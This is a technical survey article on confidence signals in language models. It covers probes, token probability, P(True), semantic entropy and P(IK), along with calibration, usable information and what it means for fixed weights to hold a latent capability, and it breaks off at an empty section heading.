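# Latent and reliable self-knowledge in language models: what confidence signals show about fixed weights

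## Confidence signals in a language model and how they are scored

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Some of the model's answers are false, and these tend to read as fluently as the true ones. Researchers have therefore looked for confidence signals, which are numbers or behaviors taken from the model itself that may indicate how likely an answer is to be right.

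A language model can give several confidence signals, and they can disagree about the same answer. The disagreement is most informative when the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed while someone questions the model or examines its workings, because nothing is added to the model between readings. The internal computations of a model with fixed weights can contain good information about its errors even when the confidence it writes out is nearly worthless. Whether that information amounts to a capability is a separate question, which is hard to discuss before knowing where the signals come from.

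### From a prompt to a token

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, answers a question about osteoclasts, a type of bone cell. Option A says that they deposit bone and option B that they resorb it; the options are otherwise identical. The prompt ends with "Explanation:", so the model has to write some reasoning before it chooses. It writes that osteoclasts break down bone tissue and correctly picks B.

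Before any of this, software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. At every layer the vector at each position draws in information from the positions before it and changes accordingly. The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position (here, the colon) into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

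$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. For two candidate answers such as A and B, only the difference between their logits matters to their relative probability. This difference is the margin. A margin of 2 in favour of B gives B about 88% of the probability that the two share.

The software then chooses a token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. In random drawing, a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. In the osteoclast example, the first word was "Osteoclasts". The software appends each new token to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete.

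### What can be read along the way

Researchers can look for confidence signals in a model's hidden states before it writes anything. Ashok and May trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state, on the output of layer 18 at the final colon. The probe predicted which option the model would choose after all its reasoning. It beat chance on all eight multiple-choice datasets they tried, and on ARC, a set of science questions, it matched the model's eventual choice 88% of the time. But when they trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was incorrect on the same kind of question, the results were close to random. Probes need access to internal states, so in practice they usually require a model with public weights.

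Token probability is a confidence signal taken from the model's output. If the whole answer is a single letter, the letter's softmax probability is a natural confidence score, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) treats true/false and multiple-choice questions as the cases where next-token probability is meaningful in this sense. Even for these questions, it matters when the probability is measured. If Llama has already written that osteoclasts break down bone, a high probability for B may reflect little more than agreement with that sentence. For longer answers, the probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. This product shrinks with length, so many researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

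The score also depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four datasets. It held each answer and its right-or-wrong label fixed and changed only the context in which the answer's token probability was measured. After a bare question, the probability ranked right answers above wrong ones barely better than chance, at 0.568 on a scale (defined below) where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it scored 0.757. The models' stated confidence in the same answers scored 0.702, which was better than token probability after the bare question but worse than token probability after the original prompt.

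P(True) is the probability a model assigns to the token for "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true or false. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the prompt first lists alternative answers the model generated, and can include up to 20 worked examples with the verdicts filled in. Like token probability, P(True) requires access to output probabilities but not to hidden states.

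A different approach is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. The difficulty is that two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. The procedure samples a number of answers, groups those that share a meaning, and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups:

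$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question and $p(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of all answers in group $c$. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with the capital of France. Suppose "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Counted as three different answers, they have an entropy of 0.94. With the two Paris answers merged, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.33, which is a fairer picture of how unsure the model is.

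When output probabilities are unavailable, a discrete variant of semantic entropy counts how many samples fall in each group. Farquhar and colleagues used this variant for GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities at the time. On smaller open models, they sampled ten answers per question. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 on the ranking scale mentioned above, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state. Those models date from 2023, and the ordering may not hold for newer ones, since P(True) appeared to improve with model size in the same experiments.

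Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, so its entropy will be low however many answers are sampled. The method can also group answers wrongly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the exact date a television service launched and others gave only the year, and the method counted this difference as uncertainty about the fact.

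The remaining signals are in the text itself. Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "fairly confident". The model produces these words token by token, like any others, and nothing in that process forces the stated confidence to match the probability of the answer. Much of its appeal is that anyone who can type a question can collect it.

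The last signal is whether the model declines to answer when it has the option. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, offered five small models from the Qwen2.5 family one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering has a higher expected score than passing only when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so each decision gives a coarse measure of confidence. They also asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Of 15,000 ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the model passed in 26.8% of those cases when given the option. The two measures were almost uncorrelated. Although these are small models from one family, the result is a reason not to assume that two text-only signals measure the same thing.

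| Signal | Where it arises | Access needed | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Hidden states, at a chosen layer and position | Internal states | Labelled examples for training |
| Token probability | Softmax output for the answer | Output probabilities | A rule for combining tokens in longer answers |
| P(True) | Softmax output for a second question | Output probabilities | A proposed answer to judge |
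| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | Output probabilities, or text only in the discrete variant | Repeated runs and a judge of meaning |
| Stated confidence | Written answer | Text only | A prompt that asks for it |
| Answering or declining | Written answer | Text only | A real option to decline |

Surveys often use a coarser division. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), for example, groups stated confidence and sampling as "black-box" signals, and token probabilities and internal states as "white-box" signals. Separating token probabilities from internal states is useful because a company can give its customers output probabilities without exposing the hidden states.

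### Calibration and discrimination

There are two quite different things to want from a confidence signal. One is that its numbers mean what they appear to mean. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A signal with this property at every level of confidence is perfectly calibrated. In symbols,

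$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Real data contain too few answers at any exact value of $p$ to check this directly. The usual workaround sorts answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left| acc_m - conf_m \right|$$

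Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and $acc_m$ and $conf_m$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The best possible score is zero.

The other thing to want is discrimination, meaning that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the scale used for the figures above. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

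$$AUROC = P(c_{right} > c_{wrong}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{right} = c_{wrong})$$

Only the order of the scores enters into it. Halving every score, or squaring it, leaves AUROC exactly where it was.

The two measures can differ widely. In an invented example, a model answers ten questions and gets five right. Signal A is 50% on every answer. Signal B is 95% on each right answer and 90% on each wrong one.

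| | Right answers | Wrong answers | ECE (one bin) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Signal B | 95% | 90% | 0.425 | 1.0 |

Signal A has an average confidence of 50% and an accuracy of 50%, so its calibration error is zero. It is also useless for deciding which answers to trust. There are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and all 25 are ties. Signal B has an average confidence of 92.5% against the same accuracy of 50%, and with all ten answers in one bin its ECE is 0.425. Yet it puts the right answer first in all 25 pairs. (The choice of bins matters too. If 90% and 95% fall into separate bins, the gaps are 0.90 and 0.05, and the ECE rises to 0.475.)

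A cut-off at 92.5% perfectly separates B's correct answers, which score above it, from its wrong answers, which score below. Histogram binning, one of several recalibration methods that Guo and colleagues describe, replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin. With a bin boundary at 92.5%, B's scores become 100% and 0%, which eliminates its calibration error without changing the network's weights. The cut-off can't be determined from B's scores alone, so finding it requires labelled answers, ideally from questions kept separate from the final test.

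No such repair exists for A. Its score is 50% all ten times, so any rule that takes only that score as input must return the same output each time and cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

Something close to signal A occurs in practice. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among samples on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Stated confidence had the lower ECE after recalibration (0.033 against 0.068, with ten bins), largely because it stayed near the overall accuracy. Agreement among samples had about twice the resolution, which measures how far accuracy in each confidence bin differs from the overall accuracy. It also had the better Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which reflects both calibration and resolution. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a signal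 can separate wrong answers from right ones.

### How a linear probe is trained and tested

Most of the signals above come straight from the model, but a probe has to be built. The researcher puts a set of questions to the model, records the hidden state at the same layer and position each time, and marks each answer right or wrong. A linear probe then learns one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, writes it as

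$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the learned weights, $b$ the constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the outputs fit the labels, and leaves the language model alone. Because a hidden state has thousands of entries and there may be only a few hundred questions, a probe can fit its training examples perfectly by coincidence. The score that counts comes from questions it has never seen. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, divided each group of 500 questions into 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. They also found that an early version of their software had recorded states from the model's output as well as from the prompt, which would have let the probe see part of the answer it was supposed to anticipate. Held-out questions do not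 protect against every mistake of this sort. Nor do they show that the probe has picked up the model's own assessment, since the wording of a question may be enough to predict how hard it is.

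## What it means for fixed weights to have a capability

Suppose a probe predicts which of a model's answers are wrong, on questions the probe has never seen. The claim that the model knows when it is wrong could mean any of four things, and the strongest could be false even if there is good evidence for the weakest.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Some outside reader can extract the information from the model's internal states | On unseen questions, the reader predicts errors better than a guess based on overall accuracy |
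| Usable | A limited procedure gets a good signal out of the unchanged weights without itself supplying the answers | Researchers fix the procedure and its budget of examples in advance, and the signal holds up on new questions |
| Used | The information affects what the model does | Altering the information inside the model changes the output in the predicted direction, and a random alteration of the same size does not |
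| Reliable | The model's own words or acts show the information by default | The result survives ordinary prompts, several wordings and more than one task, with no cut-off fitted afterwards |

A model has a latent usable capability when information passes the "usable" test but does not show in the model's default behavior. A reliable behavioral capability has to pass the last test. These are working definitions, and the four claims do not nest perfectly, because a model's later layers might use information in a form that no simple procedure can read.

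Information can be decodable from a model's hidden states, in a loose sense, without being usable by the model. When a model is asked whether 1,037 is prime, its hidden states presumably preserve the number, since the model can repeat it on request. A decoder that reads off the number and tries divisors will find 17 × 61 and correctly report that 1,037 is not prime, even if the model has done no arithmetic.

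A model may not use information even when that information is usable. Suppose that a model gets long questions wrong more often than short ones, and that its hidden states record length. A probe trained on a few hundred labels will then flag many of the errors. But the model itself may not connect length with error, and altering its record of length might leave its answers and stated confidence unchanged. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn more generally that researchers can decode a feature from a large network even if the feature contributes little to how the network functions.

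### Definitions of a latent capability

A model can also draw on information in one setting and fail to do so in another, so it uses the information, but not reliably. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an example in its appendix on alignment, using Codex, a family of OpenAI models for writing computer code. The experimenters wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error, for each of 30 programming problems. The models then attempted 158 test problems under three conditions, with each problem preceded by three correctly solved examples in the first, three buggy ones in the second, and none in the third.

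The models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap widened with model size. Telling them to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. They also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so their performance without examples was not the best the weights could do.

The appendix counts a model as capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it, and gives two sufficient conditions. The first is that prompt engineering, "model surgery", fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used, or some similar technique can make the model perform the task. The second is that the model is capable of a different task that it could not do without doing this one.

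The definition requires a technique to draw on what is latent in the model "rather than adding new capabilities", but it gives no way to tell the two apart. This hardly matters for a reworded prompt, whereas the dispute about fine-tuning is over whether it draws out a latent capability or adds a new one.

Another possible explanation of the Codex result is that buggy examples are unfamiliar input, and the model is not capable of writing good code after such a prompt. According to the appendix, this is unlikely to be a large factor because the public code in the training data contains plenty of ordinary bugs. That seems reasonable for code, but it is less obvious for confidence, since training text may contain few examples of people rating their own answers from 0 to 100.

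A single success doesn't show that a model has a capability, because a program that drew every token at random would eventually write a correct answer to anything. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accounts for luck with two cut-offs on the probability of success. A task counts as out of reach below the first, which is vanishingly small, and as a stable capability only above the second, which is higher. The choice of the higher cut-off matters a great deal. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts at a problem will solve it at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. A 1% success rate is therefore valuable if software can check the attempts, but close to worthless for someone who reads a single answer.

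A single failure is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that the wording may have been ambiguous or the grading software may have misread the answer, and it defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items.

Even repeated success can be a coincidence. A model that always writes "90%" will look perfectly calibrated, like signal A, on a test where it gets 90% right. In a long philosophical tradition, a person is able to do something if they would succeed if they tried. One adaptation of this idea to machine-learning models replaces trying with a condition on how the output is best explained. On this account, a model has an ability if, under some prompting and sampling conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed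 at the task. Researchers can check whether the output is directed at the task by changing the input. The output should change when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and otherwise stay the same. The model that always writes "90%" fails this test because its figure doesn't fall when researchers swap a right answer for a wrong one.

On this account the model is only the function from tokens to logits, and the prompt and sampling method are circumstances in which it is tested. This suits the study of fixed weights, because a new prompt changes the circumstances but not the model. The drawback is that the account does not count outputs that are not directed at the task. A model that answers yes to every question, for example, has arguably not failed at judging answers, because it has not been judging them. If excluding such outputs leaves only a narrow range of questions, success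 on those questions is weak evidence about the rest.

### Competence and performance

These definitions build on an older distinction from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf define the two terms without mentioning knowledge. In their version, performance is how closely a system's behavior meets some standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student might do well on an exam without competence by cheating, or fail despite competence because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers are quick to doubt that a language model's successes show competence, but slow to doubt that its failures show a lack of it.

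They describe three things that can lower a model's performance without affecting its competence. One is an extra demand in the task. For example, one study compared people and language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. The people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the sentences and did worse. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

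Another factor is a limit on computation. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. The model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars, who needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". With the same weights, it favoured "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. The remaining factor is interference between mechanisms. For example, a network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still spoiling its test results.

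Not everyone accepts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to machines. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that a language model's behavior directly reflects its competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) interprets him as meaning that weights and context together fix the next-word probabilities, so there is no hidden ability for distraction or haste to obscure. On this view, a model can't use extra time to correct a slip, as a person might. The glow-stick case is a problem for this view, though Katzir could answer that a model running more repetitions is in effect a different system. The disagreement would then be partly about what counts as the model. Chaz Firestone took the opposite view in 2020, arguing that a fair comparison between people and machines has to control the conditions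 of performance for both.

Hu and Levy made the distinction measurable by comparing two ways of testing what a model has learned about English. In the first, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair that differs in a single feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In the second, they put both sentences in a prompt, asked which was the better English sentence, and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". A model could in principle do equally well on both tests.

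Across six models (three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), the direct comparison nearly always gave the best results. The two measurements agreed less as the prompted task moved further from predicting the next word. Accuracy with prompts improved when both sentences appeared in the same prompt instead of separate ones, at least for models that were already above chance.

Hu and Levy conclude that a failure under prompting does not show that the model lacks the linguistic knowledge. They propose that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, competence corresponds to the information in a model's string probabilities and performance to its replies when prompted. This makes the grammar case a clear example of information that is used but not reliable. The probabilities determine every sentence the model writes, but its answers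 to questions about the same sentences can fail to reflect them.

The proposal has limits that matter for self-knowledge. In a small trial with GPT-3.5 on Mandarin sentence pairs, the order reversed: the direct comparison was right about 60% of the time and the prompts about 80%. String probability is therefore another imperfect measure of competence and cannot serve as an upper bound on it. The case for using it is also especially strong for grammar, because probable sentences tend to be well-formed. Confidence in an answer has no such natural measure. Kim and Kang found that token probability for the same answers went from nearly useless to fairly good when the preceding text changed, so it is unclear which of the two measurements would represent the model's competence.

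### What a strong enough decoder can find

The prime-number example leads to a general objection. Whether an answer is right depends on the question, the answer and the facts. If hidden states preserve the question and the answer, a decoder with enough knowledge of its own can judge whether the answer is right. On this view, the decoder's success is evidence about the decoder rather than the model.

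Part of the objection is a theorem. Let $Y$ be whether a proposed answer is right, $H$ the hidden states at all positions of one layer after the model has read the question and the proposed answer, and $A$ the single token it then writes as its verdict. The model computes $A$ from $H$, perhaps with some randomness that has nothing to do with $Y$. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then guarantees that

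$$I(Y;A) \le I(Y;H)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The verdict can never carry more information about correctness than the states it came from. (All positions have to be in $H$, because later layers can draw on any of them. A vector at one position in a middle layer may hold less than the verdict does.) Some gap between inside and outside is thus to be expected, and finding one is no discovery.

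The same theorem shows a flaw in measuring information this way. The model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so they cannot hold more information about $Y$ than the prompt did, and by this measure 32 layers of processing achieve nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with encryption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But a real reader, whose computation is limited, learns far more from the plain text.

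Their remedy is to fix in advance what the reader can do. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of prediction rules, such as all linear probes. For a reader restricted to this family, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after seeing $X$ is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

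Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the true outcome $y$ after seeing $x$. Usable information is the reduction in that penalty compared with seeing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The family $\mathcal{V}$ must let the reader ignore $X$, so the quantity is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the quantity equals ordinary mutual information.

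In the calibration example, signal B gave 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, with five of each. With logarithms to base 2, a reader who sees no signal has a penalty of 1 bit per answer. A reader who takes the figures at face value has a penalty of 0.07 bits on each right answer and 3.32 on each wrong one, for an average of about 1.70, which is worse than ignoring the signal. Signal B therefore contains no usable information for a reader who can only believe the figures or ignore them, but it contains the full bit for a reader who can also set one cut-off and learn how often the answers on each side of it are right.

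Processing can also increase usable information, although it cannot increase total information. Imagine a hidden state with two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, where the answer is right exactly when they match. The best a linear probe can do is assign every case a 50% chance of being right, so it extracts 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, which a linear probe cannot do, the product is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the same kind of probe extracts 1 bit.

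This is why the size of a gap can be informative when the reader has stated limits, even though its mere existence is not. An unlimited reader can always do at least as well with the model's hidden states as with its answers. A limited reader may do better with either, since the model's later processing may leave the information easier to read in the answers. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, semantic entropy, which is computed from sampled answers, ranked errors better than a probe on the final hidden state. So when a simple probe outperforms what the model writes, the result can be informative because no theorem guarantees it.

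*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only the usable information that another variable doesn't already provide. Conditioning on a model's stated confidence directly measures what the hidden state adds to that report. Conditioning on the text of the question instead would help separate information about the model from information about the question.

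The theory leaves the choice of reader family open. Linear probes are a convention, and a somewhat richer reader may be just as reasonable. A small family has a statistical advantage, though, because a rich one can overfit. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family is simple enough, an estimate from a finite sample is close to the true value, and the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. But a very simple family can miss a real relationship.

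### Four ways of unearthing a capability

Researchers use "eliciting" or "unearthing" a capability to mean at least four operations, which differ in what they change and in how much outside information they add.

| Operation | What it changes | Information from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Nothing in the model | One cut-off on an existing score, up to thousands of labels for a probe |
| Asking differently | The prompt | A new wording, or a few worked examples |
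| Steering | Hidden states while the model runs | A vector, a layer and a strength, usually chosen with labelled examples |
| Training | The weights | From a small set of examples to many thousands |

**Reading** can require very little added information. Picking one cut-off from 100 possible values conveys at most 6.6 bits, far too little to encode the verdicts on 1,000 questions. So if a single cut-off turns a useless signal into an accurate one, the ranking must already have been in the scores. Training a probe on 3,000 right-or-wrong labels, however, can convey up to 3,000 bits. Even if the probe does well on unseen questions, it may have learned a general rule from the labels, such as the link between length and error, that the model never contained.

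**Asking differently** usually adds few facts but can greatly change the computation. Asking for written reasoning gives the model more steps to work with, and showing two sentences side by side, as Hu and Levy did, replaces an absolute judgement with a comparison. If experimenters try many prompts on labelled questions and keep the best one, their choice also adds information, though choosing among 64 prompts conveys at most 6 bits. Worked examples add more, since the verdicts in twenty true-or-false examples carry up to 20 bits and the text can contain further facts. Experimenters can scramble the verdicts as a control. If the model does just as well, the examples were probably showing it the format of the task.

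**Steering** adds a vector to the hidden states, typically the same vector for every question. A constant vector cannot encode which questions the model got right, so if steered answers separate right from wrong, that information must come from the model's own processing. But the vector may only make "no" more likely for every question, which amounts to moving a cut-off. Steering also comes closest of the four to testing whether the model uses the information, though a large vector can produce effects that don't occur in normal operation. The evidence of use is stronger when the change to the hidden states is about as large as the differences that occur naturally between questions, and stronger still when removing the information makes the model's behavior worse.

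**Training** changes the weights, so success afterwards is direct evidence about the new weights and only indirect evidence about the original ones. The Codex appendix still accepts success after light fine-tuning as evidence of capability, and this has some experimental support. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) studied models that had a capability after their first round of training and appeared to lose it after fine-tuning. A little further training on part of the original data restored it, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the models used the capability without deleting it.

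In that study, the researchers knew that the model had once had the capability. When a model is trained to report its confidence, researchers usually don't know whether it already had the capability, and fast learning may only mean that the task is easy to learn. A better test would be to train a model that lacks the relevant information on the same examples and compare how many each model needs. Comparisons of this kind are needed to tell whether the training brings out a capability the model already had or teaches it a new one.

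## The probability a model gives to its own answer being true

Early evidence suggested that a language model's probabilities were a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2, three strong models of the time, and found their probabilities poorly calibrated on question answering. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported much better calibration with larger models and more carefully chosen question formats.

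The group, at the AI company Anthropic, studied models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion weights. Nearly all the experiments used base models, which are trained only to predict the next token of existing text, not to act as assistants.

### Multiple choice and the format of the question

Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions. Their prompt lettered the options (A), (B), (C), and they took the model's probability for each letter as its confidence in that option. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including the logic questions in LogiQA, which were hard for them. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five worked examples. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across the tasks in BIG Bench, a large public collection, so easy questions alone do not explain the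 good calibration.

Calibration was better with lettered options than in BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice. One likely reason is that a letter is a single token, while the model has to divide the probability of a written answer among its possible wordings.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" did more damage, sharply reducing both accuracy and calibration on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Even the 52-billion-weight model was biased against the new option, and twenty worked examples did not help. This could have meant that models would be poor at self-evaluation, because choosing "none of the above" requires a model to judge that every other option is wrong, not just compare them.

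Results were better with a true-or-false format, which also requires judging a single answer. For each BIG Bench question, the researchers asked separately whether the right answer and one random wrong answer were true. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Its trouble with "none of the above" therefore seems to have come more from that option than from judging answers one at a time.

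### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True) applies the true-or-false format to answers the model has produced itself. The procedure runs the model twice. In the first run, the prompt contains only a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and the software samples an answer at temperature 1. The second prompt repeats the question, adds the sampled answer on a line labelled "Proposed Answer", and ends like this:

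> Is the proposed answer:
> (A) True
> (B) False
> The proposed answer is:

The researchers then read the probabilities of the two options. If only those two count, P(True) depends on nothing but the margin between them:

$$P(\text{True}) = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the logits for the two letters and $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function that a linear probe uses. A margin of zero gives 50%.

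Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic, the missing last words of passages (Lambada), school mathematics problems (GSM8k) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). Without examples from the task, the largest model's P(True) clearly separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. Almost all the arithmetic answers scored above 50%, so the more probable verdict was "true" for nearly all of them.

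Putting twenty worked examples in the prompt largely fixed the model's calibration. It improved AUROC less, which suggests that the examples mainly showed the model how to use the scale and that it already had most of its ability to rank true answers above false ones. The condition without task examples still used a fixed prompt with six handwritten examples and their verdicts. But this was the first prompt the researchers tried, and they did not optimise it, so the result does not come from searching through many wordings.

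Performance improved further when the second prompt listed five of the model's sampled answers before asking about one of them. For the third president of the United States, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the prompt would then ask whether Monroe is right. The list helped considerably on tasks with short answers, but less on mathematics and code. A plausible explanation is that a list of short answers shows which one recurs, while two long solutions are rarely the same even if both are correct.

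As models grew, the entropy of their sampled answers became a worse predictor of which programming problems they could solve. The entropy was measured without grouping answers by meaning, and larger models wrote many different programs that worked, so varied answers no longer indicated that a model couldn't solve the problem.

The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Calibration and Brier scores are less informative here. On the harder tasks, the small models got almost every answer wrong, so a P(True) near zero for every answer gave them a very good Brier score even though it didn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

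It is less clear that P(True) measures self-knowledge. Whether Monroe was the third president is a fact about the world, and the model generally has no explicit way to tell that it wrote the proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge answers from models of other sizes. Larger models were better judges, and every model was better at telling right from wrong among the answers of smaller models. This looks like a general ability to check answers, whether the model's own or another's. Its own may be harder to check because a model tends to judge what it has just written as plausible.

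### Predicting success before answering

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is closer to self-knowledge in the ordinary sense. It predicts, from the question alone, how often the model will answer correctly. To get the training data, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the target for that question was two thirds. They then added a new output to the model and trained it, together with all the model's weights, to predict these targets.

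P(IK) is therefore only indirect evidence about the original weights. The researchers also considered asking the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped the idea after early experiments with worked examples showed no major gains on unfamiliar tasks.

The retrained 52-billion-weight model predicted its success well on new trivia questions, and to some extent on other tasks. In the table, lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

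| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

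After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well by how likely it was to be right, but its probabilities were miscalibrated. On Lambada, its probabilities were uniformly low and did worse than predicting 50% every time.

The predictions changed with the text in the prompt. The model predicted an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the prediction rose to 78%, although the model had been trained to make these predictions from questions alone. Hints for mathematics problems also raised the predictions, and misleading hints did so to some extent.

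But P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, the researchers trained two 12-billion-weight models, A and B, with the same design but on different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only B did. B's average was 0.477 on questions that only B answered correctly and 0.409 on those that only A did. Both differences are in the direction expected if P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge, but they are small.

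They also trained each model on the other's record of successes and failures. Starting from A or B, the trained models predicted A's record almost equally well (AUROC 0.8633 from A and 0.8631 from B), but starting from B gave better predictions of B's record (0.8717, against 0.8460 from A). If training had mainly brought out a model's private knowledge, each model should have had a clear advantage in predicting its own record. The control is imperfect because A and B knew many of the same things. Even so, much of what P(IK) learned appears to be how difficult questions are in general, with a modest contribution specific to the model.

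### What preference training does to the probabilities

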